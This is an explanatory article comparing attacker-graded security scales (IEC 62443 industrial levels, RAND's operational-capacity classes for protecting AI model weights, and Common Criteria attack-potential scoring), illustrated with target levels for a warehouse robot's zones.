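# Security levels graded by the attacker, for AI systems and robots

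## What a security level measures

A security level is a grade of protection against unauthorised disclosure, access or operation, based on the attacker that the protection should withstand. The best-known scale of this kind is in IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA). Engineers first applied the series in process plants and have since extended it to building automation, medical devices and transport. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND applied the same idea to AI, with five levels for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

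For a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse, disclosure would be a leak of the floor maps and camera images in its memory. Access would be a stranger logging in to its maintenance account, even without changing anything. Operation would be someone driving the robot or raising its speed limit without permission. A stranger could control the robot without taking any files, so protecting its data is only part of securing it.

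Whether the robot is secure against such a breach depends on the attacker. A careless technician might connect a laptop to the wrong robot and start loading another machine's settings, but a password and a confirmation screen will probably prevent this. Those measures will hardly delay a team with enough money and months of time to buy a robot of the same model, take the controller apart and find a flaw unknown to the manufacturer.

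### The five industrial levels

The levels in IEC 62443 run from SL 0 to SL 4. RAND's scale for model weights also uses "SL", so calling the IEC levels "industrial levels" avoids confusion. The table follows *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), with SL 0 added.

| Industrial level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
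|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 0 | No requirement | – | – | – | – |
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

PLCnext's *Security Levels*, a guide for users of an industrial control platform, gives an example for each level. SL 1 covers an operator who disregards the instructions, and SL 2 covers an internet user with common skills who runs automated tools against many plants at once. SL 3 covers an expert who adapts tools to one plant for profit, and SL 4 covers a government organisation that pursues a chosen target with whatever resources that takes. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) also puts states at SL 4, along with the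 ability to develop attacks on flaws that nobody else knows about. Its example is Industroyer, malicious software that tripped circuit breakers at a substation near Kyiv in 2016 (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, *Cyber security of OT networks*, 2025).

The technician in the warehouse clearly falls under SL 1. The team is harder to place because SL 3 and SL 4 describe attackers with the same means and skills, and differ only in whether resources are "moderate" or "extended" and motivation is "moderate" or "high". The definitions give no figures for these words, so two competent assessors could grade the same team differently. RAND later tried to reduce this problem by defining classes of attacker with specific numbers of people and amounts of time and money.

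SL 1 covers no deliberate attack, though it is easy to misread as basic protection against one. For this reason, ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) recommends SL 2 as the minimum for off-the-shelf components. ISASecure runs a certification programme for such products and so has an interest in the advice, but its reading of SL 1 agrees with the definition. In one of the paper's examples, everyone in the same role may share one account at SL 1, but a requirement enhancement (a stricter addition to a basic requirement) at SL 2 obliges the component to tell individual people apart, so that an owner can trace an action to whoever took it.

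Each level includes everything below it. ISASecure counts 50 requirements for components at SL 1, 93 at SL 2, 116 at SL 3 and 122 at SL 4. The list nearly doubles from SL 1, which covers accidents, to SL 2, which covers a weakly motivated attacker. It grows by only six from SL 3, which covers a moderately funded specialist, to SL 4, which covers an attacker with extended resources. The count is a crude measure, since one requirement may be much harder to meet than ten others. But six additions are few for such a large difference between attackers, and a component with every SL 4 feature may not hold out against a state.

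### Zones, conduits and seven numbers

Few sites need the same protection everywhere, so IEC 62443 has the owner divide a system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs. ISA (2020) defines a conduit as a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and share security requirements. In the warehouse, the controllers that stop a robot when a person steps in front of it could form one zone, the server that assigns the robots their routes another, and the office computers a third. The radio link between the robots and the server would be a conduit. According to ISAGCA, the standard requires or recommends, for example, separating business systems from control systems and giving separate treatment to safety-related assets, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and anything that connects through an outside network.

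The division is meant to contain intruders, so that someone who breaks into a weakly protected office network cannot easily move on to the control room. But drawing a boundary and assigning it a level does not enforce the separation. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), a paper on deriving network access rules from threat analyses, points out that a level states the designers' goal for a zone but does not by itself select any rule. An engineer must still decide which devices may talk to the route server, and about what.

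A zone can also have a separate level for each of the seven foundational requirements, the categories into which IEC 62443 groups its technical requirements. The last two columns of the following table show the example zones from IEC's background page on the series.

| Foundational requirement | What it covers | First example zone | Second example zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | Establishing which person, program or device is connecting | 3 | 2 |
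| 2. Use control | Holding each user to the permitted actions, and monitoring them | 3 | 2 |
| 3. System integrity | Preventing unauthorised changes | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Data confidentiality | Preventing disclosure of data, stored or in transit | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Restricted data flow | Dividing networks and limiting unnecessary traffic | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Timely response to events | Reporting violations, keeping evidence and correcting the fault | 1 | 1 |
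| 7. Resource availability | Keeping essential functions running | 3 | 0 |

Engineers write the first zone as a list called a vector, (3,3,3,1,2,1,3). It suits a place where secrecy matters little but a false command or a stoppage would do great harm. No single number describes the zone well, because "SL 3" would overstate its confidentiality and "SL 1" would understate most of its other protection. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) calculates that five possible values in each of seven positions give 5⁷, or 78,125, vectors.

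The case for the vector goes back to Gilsinn and Schierholz (2010), in *Security Assurance Levels*. They argued that security involves a much broader set of consequences than safety, and of circumstances that could lead to them, and that one number cannot easily represent them all. Peterson, a commentator on industrial security, objected the same year that plant owners want one simple number and that seven make matters worse. His more basic complaint was that extending phrases such as "someone using simple means" to all seven headings did not settle which safeguards would stop that person.

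In practice, people still use a single number, mostly for products. ISASecure's totals cover all seven headings, so a component counted as "at SL 2" has met the SL 2 requirements under every heading that applies to it. This is a reasonable shorthand for an off-the-shelf product, but for a zone in a working plant it omits the separate levels that the vector records. A statement that a site "is SL 3" is therefore incomplete without the level for each heading.

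### Target, capability and achieved levels

Target, capability and achieved levels all use the same notation, and confusing them is probably the easiest way to misjudge a claim. A target level is the level a zone or conduit needs, according to its owner's risk assessment. A capability level is the highest level a product can support when properly installed and configured. An achieved level is the level the installed system reaches.

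Suppose the warehouse owner sets a target of SL 2 for identifying users in the robots' zone and buys controllers with a capability of SL 3. The installer then sets up one shared account for the whole night shift. The capability is still SL 3 and the target is still SL 2, but the installed robots achieve only SL 1 for that requirement. When the achieved level is below the target, the owner has to take further measures.

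A zone can be strong even if one of its components is weak. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of the series that sets requirements for whole systems, does not require every component to meet every requirement, because other parts of the system can compensate. The standard calls this a compensating countermeasure. For example, an old robot controller without individual accounts might sit behind a gateway that makes each technician log in separately. This matters a good deal in plants that keep equipment for decades.

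It is less clear whether outside help may also raise the component's own capability level. ISAGCA says it may not, because a capability level describes what a product can do natively. In *Terminology in IEC 62443*, the engineer Huehn finds the same rule in parts 2 and 3 of the series, but also finds passages in part 4-2, on components, that appear to let a component meet a requirement with external assistance. Two suppliers could therefore state the same capability level even though one supplier's component relies on a gateway that the buyer has yet to purchase.

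The achieved level has a smaller ambiguity. The 2013 text defines it as the result of checking a design against the list of requirements, whereas ISAGCA describes it as a measurement of the running system after commissioning. ISAGCA's reading is more useful for judging claims, because a design document won't reveal that night-shift staff share an account.

### Safety levels and maturity levels

Robot makers also use safety integrity levels, which look similar to security levels but grade how reliably a safety function, such as the emergency stop, must work. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. Peterson gives the range as one in a hundred million to one in a billion for level 4, the highest, and one in a hundred thousand to one in a million for level 1, the lowest. For functions in continuous use, these rates are failures per hour. Engineers can estimate them because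 components wear out in ways they can count.

Nobody can count attackers in the same way. Their motivation varies with the target, and Peterson noted a lack of data on threats and on how often control components are compromised. An industrial security level therefore does not include a probability. SL 3 means that a standards committee has agreed that a set of requirements is suitable against a certain kind of attacker, not that one attack in a thousand succeeds.

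A good safety rating is not evidence of security either. Failure rates are based on accidental faults, but an intruder can disable a safety function just when someone needs it. Vardhan and colleagues include the case of Triton, malicious software that reached the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. These systems are meant to bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong.

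Safety levels and security levels overlap at the bottom of the scale, where the "attacker" is only a person making a mistake. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* counts 41 system requirements at SL 1 and finds that safety standards directly cover more than half of them, and that railway safety systems usually meet about another quarter as good practice. This is a reason to expect a safety-certified robot to be near SL 1 already, but not to expect it to reach a higher level.

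A draft European standard, prEN 50742, uses the similar term "safety-related security levels". *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) explains that these levels grade how much protection a safety function needs against corruption. Level 0 requires no particular measures, because the equipment is isolated or has no effect on safety, and level 3 covers sophisticated attackers on highly interconnected systems. The grading starts from the harm a corrupted function could do, so level 2 on this scale is not equivalent to SL 2.

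Maturity levels grade the organisation. ISAGCA describes four. At the first, work is improvised and often undocumented; at the second, written policies exist and staff are trained to follow them; at the third, the whole organisation demonstrably follows repeatable processes; at the fourth, it measures those processes and keeps improving them. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024), the current edition of the requirements for plant owners, includes a maturity model of this kind. A warehouse could have a high maturity level and still run robots that cannot tell one user from another, or have robots with strong security features and never delete the accounts of people who have left. Part 2-2 of the series, still unreleased when ISAGCA compiled its list in June 2025, combines the security level and maturity level into one rating for an installed system.

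### History and recent changes

The industrial levels come from ISA99, the ISA committee on control-system security. Its early standard on terminology and models, ISA (2007), is now part 1-1 of IEC 62443. By 2010 the committee had drafted four "security assurance levels" with wording similar to today's, including simple and sophisticated means and, at the top level, extended resources. The short definitions that Peterson quoted did not yet include skills or motivation.

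The system requirements, part 3-3, followed in 2013. ISA99 and an IEC working group wrote them together, drawing on two general catalogues of information-security controls, and assigned each requirement to a level. This supplied the list that Peterson had found missing, but experts compiled it by agreement, without measuring which safeguards defeat which attackers. Part 4-2 extended the scheme to individual components in 2019, and in 2020 part 3-2 set out how to divide a system into zones and assign targets. RAND's 2024 report graded protection by attacker for AI developers, whose main worry is theft of the model.

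No new edition in 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the definitions of SL 0 to SL 4. IEC (2025) added guidance on internet-connected industrial devices in December 2025 and said several parts were being revised. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, from November 2026, still uses the 2013 edition of part 3-3.

In early 2026 the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to part 4-2, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026). It would change the wording of the component requirements to bring them into line with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. According to the cover of the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), the deadline for responses is 5 June 2026 and the text is not yet a European Standard.

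The draft keeps the four attackers almost unchanged but makes a weaker claim about protection against them. A security level has so far measured confidence that a system is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. The draft defines it as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". Under the draft, SL 3 "reduces at minimum the risk" of misuse by a skilled attacker with moderate resources, where it previously offered "protection against" one. The new wording is more accurate, since a list of features cannot show that a component has no flaws. It would also make clear that a supplier's SL 3 claim means the component has the measures a committee chose with that attacker in mind, and that the attacker may still get in.

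## Describing the attacker

Whoever sets a security level must first choose a scale and place the expected attacker on it. IEC 62443 describes the attacker's attributes, and RAND describes the size of the operation an attacker can mount. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, score the effort a particular attack takes.

### Four attributes without figures

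Manufacturers explaining the industrial levels to customers interpret the vague terms for means, resources, skills and motivation differently. Schneider Electric's product guide *IEC 62443 Standard* places cybercrime at SL 2, with the resources of an isolated individual, and takes the "moderate" resources of SL 3 to mean a hacker group. A gang that wants to stop the warehouse robots and demand a ransom therefore fits SL 2 by its purpose but SL 3 by its size. PLCnext places experts who attack for profit at SL 3. Choosing SL 3 over SL 2 adds 23 requirements for a component, by ISASecure's count.

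In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) test the wording of the levels on an imaginary teenager who is good at hacking competitions. She has a few weeks to spare, free analysis software and some knowledge from Wikipedia of Modbus, a common industrial protocol. They judge that she could exploit most manufacturers' own extensions of Modbus, but find it unclear whether she is a level 3 or a level 4 attacker. Level 4 seems too high for someone with no money, but no level describes her combination of sophisticated means and low resources.

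Many other combinations have no level either. The definitions use two grades of means, three of resources, two of skills and three of motivation, which allows 36 kinds of attacker. SL 2, SL 3 and SL 4 describe three of them. Some of the other 33 are implausible, but others are common. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) reports a growing number of unsophisticated attacks that use a great deal of computing power from cloud services or networks of hijacked machines.

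*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* handles attackers whose attributes fall at different levels by scoring resources, know-how and motivation separately for each zone and conduit. It also notes that an attacker with more resources than skills could use those resources to acquire skills, which is a good reason to grade such attackers by their resources. Skill is harder to convert into resources, since a skilled teenager, for example, cannot easily recruit a hundred colleagues.

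Motivation depends on the target as well as the attacker, unlike means, resources and skills, which stay the same from one target to the next. A group that would spend a year attacking a power grid may not spend an afternoon attacking a warehouse. According to the railway paper, motivation also depends on where the attack takes place and whether anyone could trace it, so an owner can reduce it to some extent, for example by recording who uses the maintenance account.

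The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) distinguishes three things people infer from an attacker's motivation: how likely an attack is, how much the asset is worth, and how much expertise and money the attacker is willing to use. The board considers probability difficult to derive from motivation except at the extremes, and it calls the value of an asset subjective. The third inference affects the grade directly, because an agency with enormous resources but little interest in warehouses will commit few of those resources to attacking one. SL 4 combines extended resources with high motivation, so it is not obvious which level fits an attacker with extended resources and low motivation.

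### RAND's five classes of operation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) avoids this difficulty by grading the operation instead of the attacker. It defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class gives figures for the people, time and money that go into one operation, and describes the infrastructure and access available at its start. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the theft of AI research methods.

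| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Infrastructure and access at the start | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access | Professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
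| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access, except for insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
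| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The budget is for one operation, so it already reflects how much the attacker cares about the target. A capable hacker group belongs to OC2 when it attacks at random and to OC3 when it spends months on one victim. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The teenager Wetzels and colleagues describe, who has a few weeks and almost no money, is at most OC2.

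Each class includes the capacities of every class below it. RAND's definitions do this by setting upper limits, so an OC3 operation is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" one by ten professionals with the stated time and money. A team that can find an unknown flaw can also try a leaked password, so a system that stopped the ten professionals' best technique but let in a hobbyist would not be secure against the professionals either. Since OC3 includes insiders, anyone who plans for OC4 should also expect the attacker to have inside help.

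The classes are unevenly spaced. The budget limit rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum. The numbers 1 to 5 give only their order, so the average of two classes has no clear meaning.

The budgets at the top of the scale need careful reading. RAND warns that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays only the additional cost of reusing them. For example, someone might estimate that a flaw for running code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already has one can use it in several operations. An owner who argues that an attack would cost more than the target is worth may therefore be counting money the attacker has already spent.

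A class also describes a single operation, not how many the owner will face. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A warehouse may therefore be at greater risk from many OC1 attempts than from an OC4 operation, which may never happen.

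RAND worked out the classes with experts and interviewed 32 people for the report. They agreed much more closely about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 can do than about those in OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. OC4 and OC5 are useful as planning assumptions, but outsiders have little evidence to check them against.

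### Scoring the attack

Common Criteria evaluators take a specific way of defeating a product and add up points for the effort it requires. The sum is called the attack potential. The table gives the points from the 2022 methodology.

| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
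| Expertise | General knowledge of the technology and of attack methods | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Information about this particular product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Access to the product, by duration and number of samples | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
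| Equipment | Hardware and software | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. Motivation earns no points. The board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects several cross-references and still directs evaluators to these tables.

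The methodology's example is a terminal where users log in with a number of four to six digits. The digits must all differ and must not form a run such as 4567. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeated digits, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. An attacker has to try half of these on average, or 2,513. The terminal allows 60 attempts an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. The attack scores 1 point for taking between one day and one week. The board gives no points for anything else because a layman could do this at an unguarded terminal. It calls a total of 1 too low to rate, although its own table starts Basic at 0.

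Evaluators could score an attack on a robot in the same way. For example, an attacker might trick a technician into revealing the password for the warehouse robots' maintenance account, connect through the remote-service link and raise a robot's speed limit.

1. **Elapsed time:** The attacker needs a few days to deceive the technician and learn the maintenance menu. This scores 1.
2. **Expertise:** The attacker has to understand how such robots handle logins and settings but does not have to invent a technique. "Proficient" scores 3.
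3. **Knowledge of the product:** The manufacturer shares the service manual only under a confidentiality agreement, which makes the information "restricted". This scores 3.
4. **Window of opportunity:** The attacker needs access to one robot for less than a day. "Easy" scores 1.
5. **Equipment:** An ordinary laptop is enough. This scores 0.

The total is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8, which is Basic. The Common Criteria have five grades of vulnerability assessment, and a product that a Basic attack can defeat fails all of them.

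The result depends on a few judgements. If only certain teams within the manufacturer had the manual, the knowledge would be "sensitive" and score 7, raising the total to 12, which is Enhanced-Basic. If the manual were public and the menu simple enough for a layman, the total would fall to 2.

A countermeasure also changes the score. Suppose the maintenance account requires both the password and a secret stored in the robot's controller. The attacker might then have to buy a robot of the same model and study it in a laboratory. If that took an expert three months with specialised equipment, the total would be 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 24, at the top of the High range. The higher score applies only if no easier attack remains. The board warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may be easier to exploit together.

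The board says the values are not mathematically proven and expects evaluators to adjust them to the technology. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a version for certain hardware, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which treats the number of samples and the window of opportunity as separate factors. The factors can also substitute for one another. An expert needs less time than a beginner, and a beginner needs less expertise once someone has published a tool or an AI system can help.

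The scale distinguishes attacks that take less effort in more detail than those that take the most. An attack that takes one expert five months scores 15 + 6 = 21 before any other factor, which is High, and an OC3 operation has the resources for it. An attack that takes experts in several fields more than six months scores 19 + 8 = 27, which is Beyond High, and an OC4 operation has the resources for that. The Common Criteria's strictest assessment covers attacks up to High, so it stops roughly where RAND's state operations begin. The scale cannot be used to distinguish OC4 from OC5, because time beyond six months adds no points and a team of 1,000 scores no more for expertise than a small group of specialists.

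### The same number, different attackers

The industrial levels in IEC 62443 and RAND's attacker classes both start at 1 and end with states, but their numbers do not match. SL 1 in IEC 62443 covers mistakes, for which RAND has no class, while RAND's lowest class, OC1, is already a deliberate attacker. RAND's SL1 for model weights is designed to thwart OC1, so it addresses attackers whom IEC 62443 places at SL 2. PLCnext gives automated attacks on many plants at once as an example of SL 2, and these closely resemble the untargeted mass attacks in OC1.

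The following table compares the definitions by example. It is an approximate reading and not an official conversion.

| Attacker | Industrial level | RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who makes a mistake | SL 1 | None |
| Hobbyist with ready-made tools | SL 2 | OC1 |
| Professional with several weeks and $10,000 | SL 2 or SL 3 | OC2 |
| Criminal group of ten with several months and $1 million | SL 2 or SL 3 | OC3 |
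| Technician who turns against the employer | No clear place | OC3 |
| State agency with 100 people for a year | SL 4 | OC4 |
| A leading state's top-priority operation | SL 4 | OC5 |

The mismatch is most serious at level 4. SL 4 is the top of the industrial scale, and both Schneider Electric and PLCnext use it for state attackers without distinguishing between operations of different sizes. OC4 excludes a state's largest operations, which may have ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money as an OC4 operation. A buyer offered "level 4" has to ask which scale the supplier means and, if it is the industrial one, what size of state operation the supplier assumed.

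### Insiders

A single scale works well when attackers with more money also have more skill and better access. Insiders break this pattern. A warehouse technician with a grievance has a valid password, knows the robots well and may be highly motivated, but has no budget. Under IEC 62443, the technician's means and resources suggest SL 2, the skills at least SL 3, and the motivation SL 4.

*An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2020) keeps such attributes separate. In its example profiles, an insider has on-site access and finances of 100, the same as an ordinary user, while a nation state has finances of 100,000 but works from off site. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how an insider can rank at the bottom by money and near the top by access.

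RAND places insiders in OC3 alongside criminal groups because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, even though it expects insiders to have far fewer resources and less expertise. The measures overlap only in part, since background checks on staff do little against a gang abroad and an insider can often reach a system that is hidden from the internet. RAND therefore combines both sets of measures in its benchmark for weight level SL3.

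RAND excludes insiders from the attackers considered at weight level SL2, although it acknowledges that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An organisation that chooses SL2 because it expects only opportunistic outsiders has not planned for attacks by its own staff. It could add measures against insiders without adopting the rest of SL3, but the level number alone doesn't indicate that they are needed.

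The Common Criteria have a similar gap for a different reason. The technician's attack would earn few points because it needs little time and no special equipment, so a product should have to resist it. But evaluations typically rest on the assumption that administrators always follow the security policy, as the Common Criteria Maintenance Board notes in its definition of "administrator". An evaluation based on this assumption doesn't cover attacks by a malicious administrator, however easy they are.

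### States that use simple means

States can use simple attacks as well as the sophisticated ones that descriptions of SL 4 associate with them. In November 2023 hackers broke into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics at water facilities in the United States. In a joint advisory that December, the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies attributed the attacks to a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The agencies reported that the group had reached the controllers over the internet and used default passwords.

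This group belongs at SL 4 if graded by its sponsor, but at SL 2 or OC1 if graded by its method. Using a published default password on a device that anyone can reach would score close to 0 under the Common Criteria. An owner could have stopped this attack by changing the password and taking the controller off the internet, without most of the measures required at SL 4.

Such openings are common. Wetzels and colleagues examined 45 families of industrial products from ten large manufacturers and found at least one trivial weakness in every one. More than a third of the 53 weaknesses they reported could expose login details, for example because a product sent passwords as plain text, had passwords built permanently into its software or had undocumented default passwords. They also found several thousand of the affected devices on the internet. The sample covers widely used products but does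 not represent all industrial equipment, because they chose products that were common among the customers of Forescout, the security company where two of them work.

AI developers have the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which attacks each class could carry out, and the experts judged some feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and deceiving employees. The report attributes the success of these attacks mainly to human and process failures on the defender's side. Every higher class can use the same methods, and has good reason to, because simple attacks let it keep expensive tools secret for later use.

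An attacker's class limits the resources the attacker can use, but it does not predict how much the attacker will use. To estimate that, the owner has to look for the easiest way in, as an attack-potential score does. A small water utility could misread the attacker scale in two ways. It might decide that no state would bother with it and neglect its passwords, or it might decide that nothing short of SL 4 could keep a state out and give up.

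### Why RAND accepts one scale anyway

RAND puts attackers on one scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification because they differ in funding, expertise, numbers, access and infrastructure. It does so because AI companies and policymakers want to require stronger security as models become more capable, and for that they need an ordered series of attackers. Several companies' voluntary safety policies already defined levels by the attackers a model should be secured against, but lacked concrete plans for the security measures.

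RAND also considers letting each organisation describe its own attackers and set its own requirements instead. This makes it easier to fit security to local needs. But without a common reference, organisations can reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker. RAND finds this approach acceptable when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem when a failure would affect society more widely.

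The argument is strongest for developers of powerful AI models, because outsiders have to compare their claims. It is weaker for a warehouse owner, who bears much of the loss and can describe the likely attackers directly. Even for AI developers, RAND advises readers to find the class that fits best and adapt their security where the attackers they expect differ from it. The published figures let readers see such differences, for example when an expected attacker has OC2's budget but much better access.

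The warehouse owner could do the same in a few lines, listing, for example, an outside professional in OC2, a technician with a valid maintenance login, and anyone who scans the internet for default passwords. The railway paper advises assessing a realistic attacker rather than starting from the resources that a successful attack would require. An owner who starts from the worst imaginable attack will list a state as an attacker for every system, even low-risk ones such as office printers.

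## Setting a target level for each part of the system

After describing the likely attackers, the owner has to decide how much protection each part of the system needs. Part 3-2 of IEC 62443 sets out a procedure for this. The introduction to the ISA edition (2020) says there is "no simple recipe" for securing a control system, because systems face different risks and organisations tolerate different amounts of risk. The document therefore lists what the owner must do but mostly lets the owner choose the method. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) is a guide to suitable methods.

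The example in this section is a warehouse robot that drives to a shelf, picks up a box with its arm and takes it to a packing station. A motion and safety controller drives the wheels and the arm and stops them when a person comes too close. An onboard computer runs a learned model that finds boxes in camera images and works out how to grip them. A fleet server assigns tasks to the robots, and the maker sends new software and model versions over an update link.

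The series also suits mobile machines. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) calls it the most relevant international standard for robot security, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025) uses it to assess autonomous forestry machines.

### Drawing the boundaries

The owner first defines the system, including its perimeter and every point of access. The robot's radio and update links are obvious access points. The service socket under a cover on the chassis is easier to forget, as is the laptop that a technician plugs into it twice a year.

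The next step is a rough initial risk assessment, in which the owner works out the worst that could happen if someone took over the system. At this stage, under the guide, the owner sets the likelihood of a successful attack to one. If the owner could tolerate that outcome, the detailed assessment is unnecessary, though this should be rare, according to the guide. The robot needs the detailed assessment because its arm could kill someone.

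The owner then divides the system into zones and conduits. The rules in part 3-2 about what to keep apart settle most of the robot's layout:

- Safety-related equipment needs its own zone, and if the owner cannot separate it from other equipment, the whole zone counts as safety-related. The robot's motion and safety functions share one controller, so all of that controller falls under this rule.
- Wireless devices belong in different zones from wired ones. The onboard computer holds the robot's radio, so it cannot share a zone with the controller, to which it is wired.
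- Control equipment must be separate from business systems, which keeps the fleet server out of the office computers' zone.
- Devices that connect through outside networks need their own zone. The maker's servers are in such a zone, and the update link is the conduit from it.
- Temporarily connected devices, such as the technician's laptop, also go in a separate zone.

A warehouse with 40 robots does not need a separate assessment for each one. The *(Cyber) Security Guideline* (2023) from four European railway groups (EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA) allows the same zone definition to be used at several locations. It also warns that a security zone, which groups equipment for analysis, is not the same as a network segment. Dividing the network meets only some of a zone's requirements.

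Conduits get less attention than zones. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* cites earlier work that found the guidance on implementing them limited, and the railway groups' assessment tool assesses a conduit only if the user turns it into a zone. Conduits matter most where they connect zones with different needs. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, says such connections need other types of conduit, such as filters or one-way links. A filter between the robot's onboard computer and its controller could let movement commands through and block any attempt to change the speed limit.

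### Assessing each zone

For each zone and conduit, the assessors list the threats and the known weaknesses. They record the worst consequence of each threat and estimate how likely it is without any safeguards. Consequence and likelihood together give the unmitigated risk. The assessors set the target level at this point, before they take existing safeguards into account. They then estimate the risk again with those safeguards and compare the result with what the owner tolerates. If the remaining risk is too high, they add measures, or the owner accepts the risk or transfers it, for example through insurance.

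The order matters because an existing safeguard should not lower the target. Suppose the fleet server is behind a good firewall. If the assessors counted the firewall first, they might decide the server needs only SL 1, and an engineer could later remove the firewall without breaching the target. Under part 3-2, the server keeps its higher target and the firewall helps to meet it.

The owner records the results in a cybersecurity requirements specification, which describes the system and its zones, the physical and network surroundings, the expected threats, the tolerable risk and any legal requirements. Finally, the managers responsible for the process have to approve the assessment, because the experts who carry it out usually have no authority to accept a risk for the company.

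### Illustrative targets for the robot

The following targets are illustrative. They assume that people walk among the warehouse's robots and that the strongest likely attacker is a criminal group with moderate resources. The columns are the seven foundational requirements.

| Part | Identification | Use control | Integrity | Confidentiality | Data flow | Response | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
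| Motion and safety controller | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Onboard computer | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fleet server | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Update link | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The controller's targets are mostly 3 because a criminal group could reach it through the fleet server, and a false command could kill someone. Confidentiality is 1 because a thief would gain little from the controller's speed settings. Response is 2 because the controller passes its records to the fleet server, where staff can watch all the robots at once. Availability is 2 because a stopped robot is usually safe, but an arm that fails while holding a heavy box above someone is dangerous.

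The onboard computer has a lower target for integrity than for confidentiality. Someone who tampered with the model could make the arm crush boxes, but the controller would still enforce its limits on speed and force. The confidentiality target is 3 because the model is valuable, a rival of the maker could buy a used robot and take it apart, and the camera images show the warehouse staff. Identification and use control have to be 3 as well, since encrypting the model achieves little if a stranger can log in as an engineer and copy it. Availability is 1 because one idle robot is a minor problem.

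The fleet server's availability target is 3 because stopping it would stop the whole warehouse, which is what a criminal group demanding a ransom wants. Its response target is also 3 because the records from every robot are collected there. Its confidentiality target is 2 because it holds floor maps and order lists.

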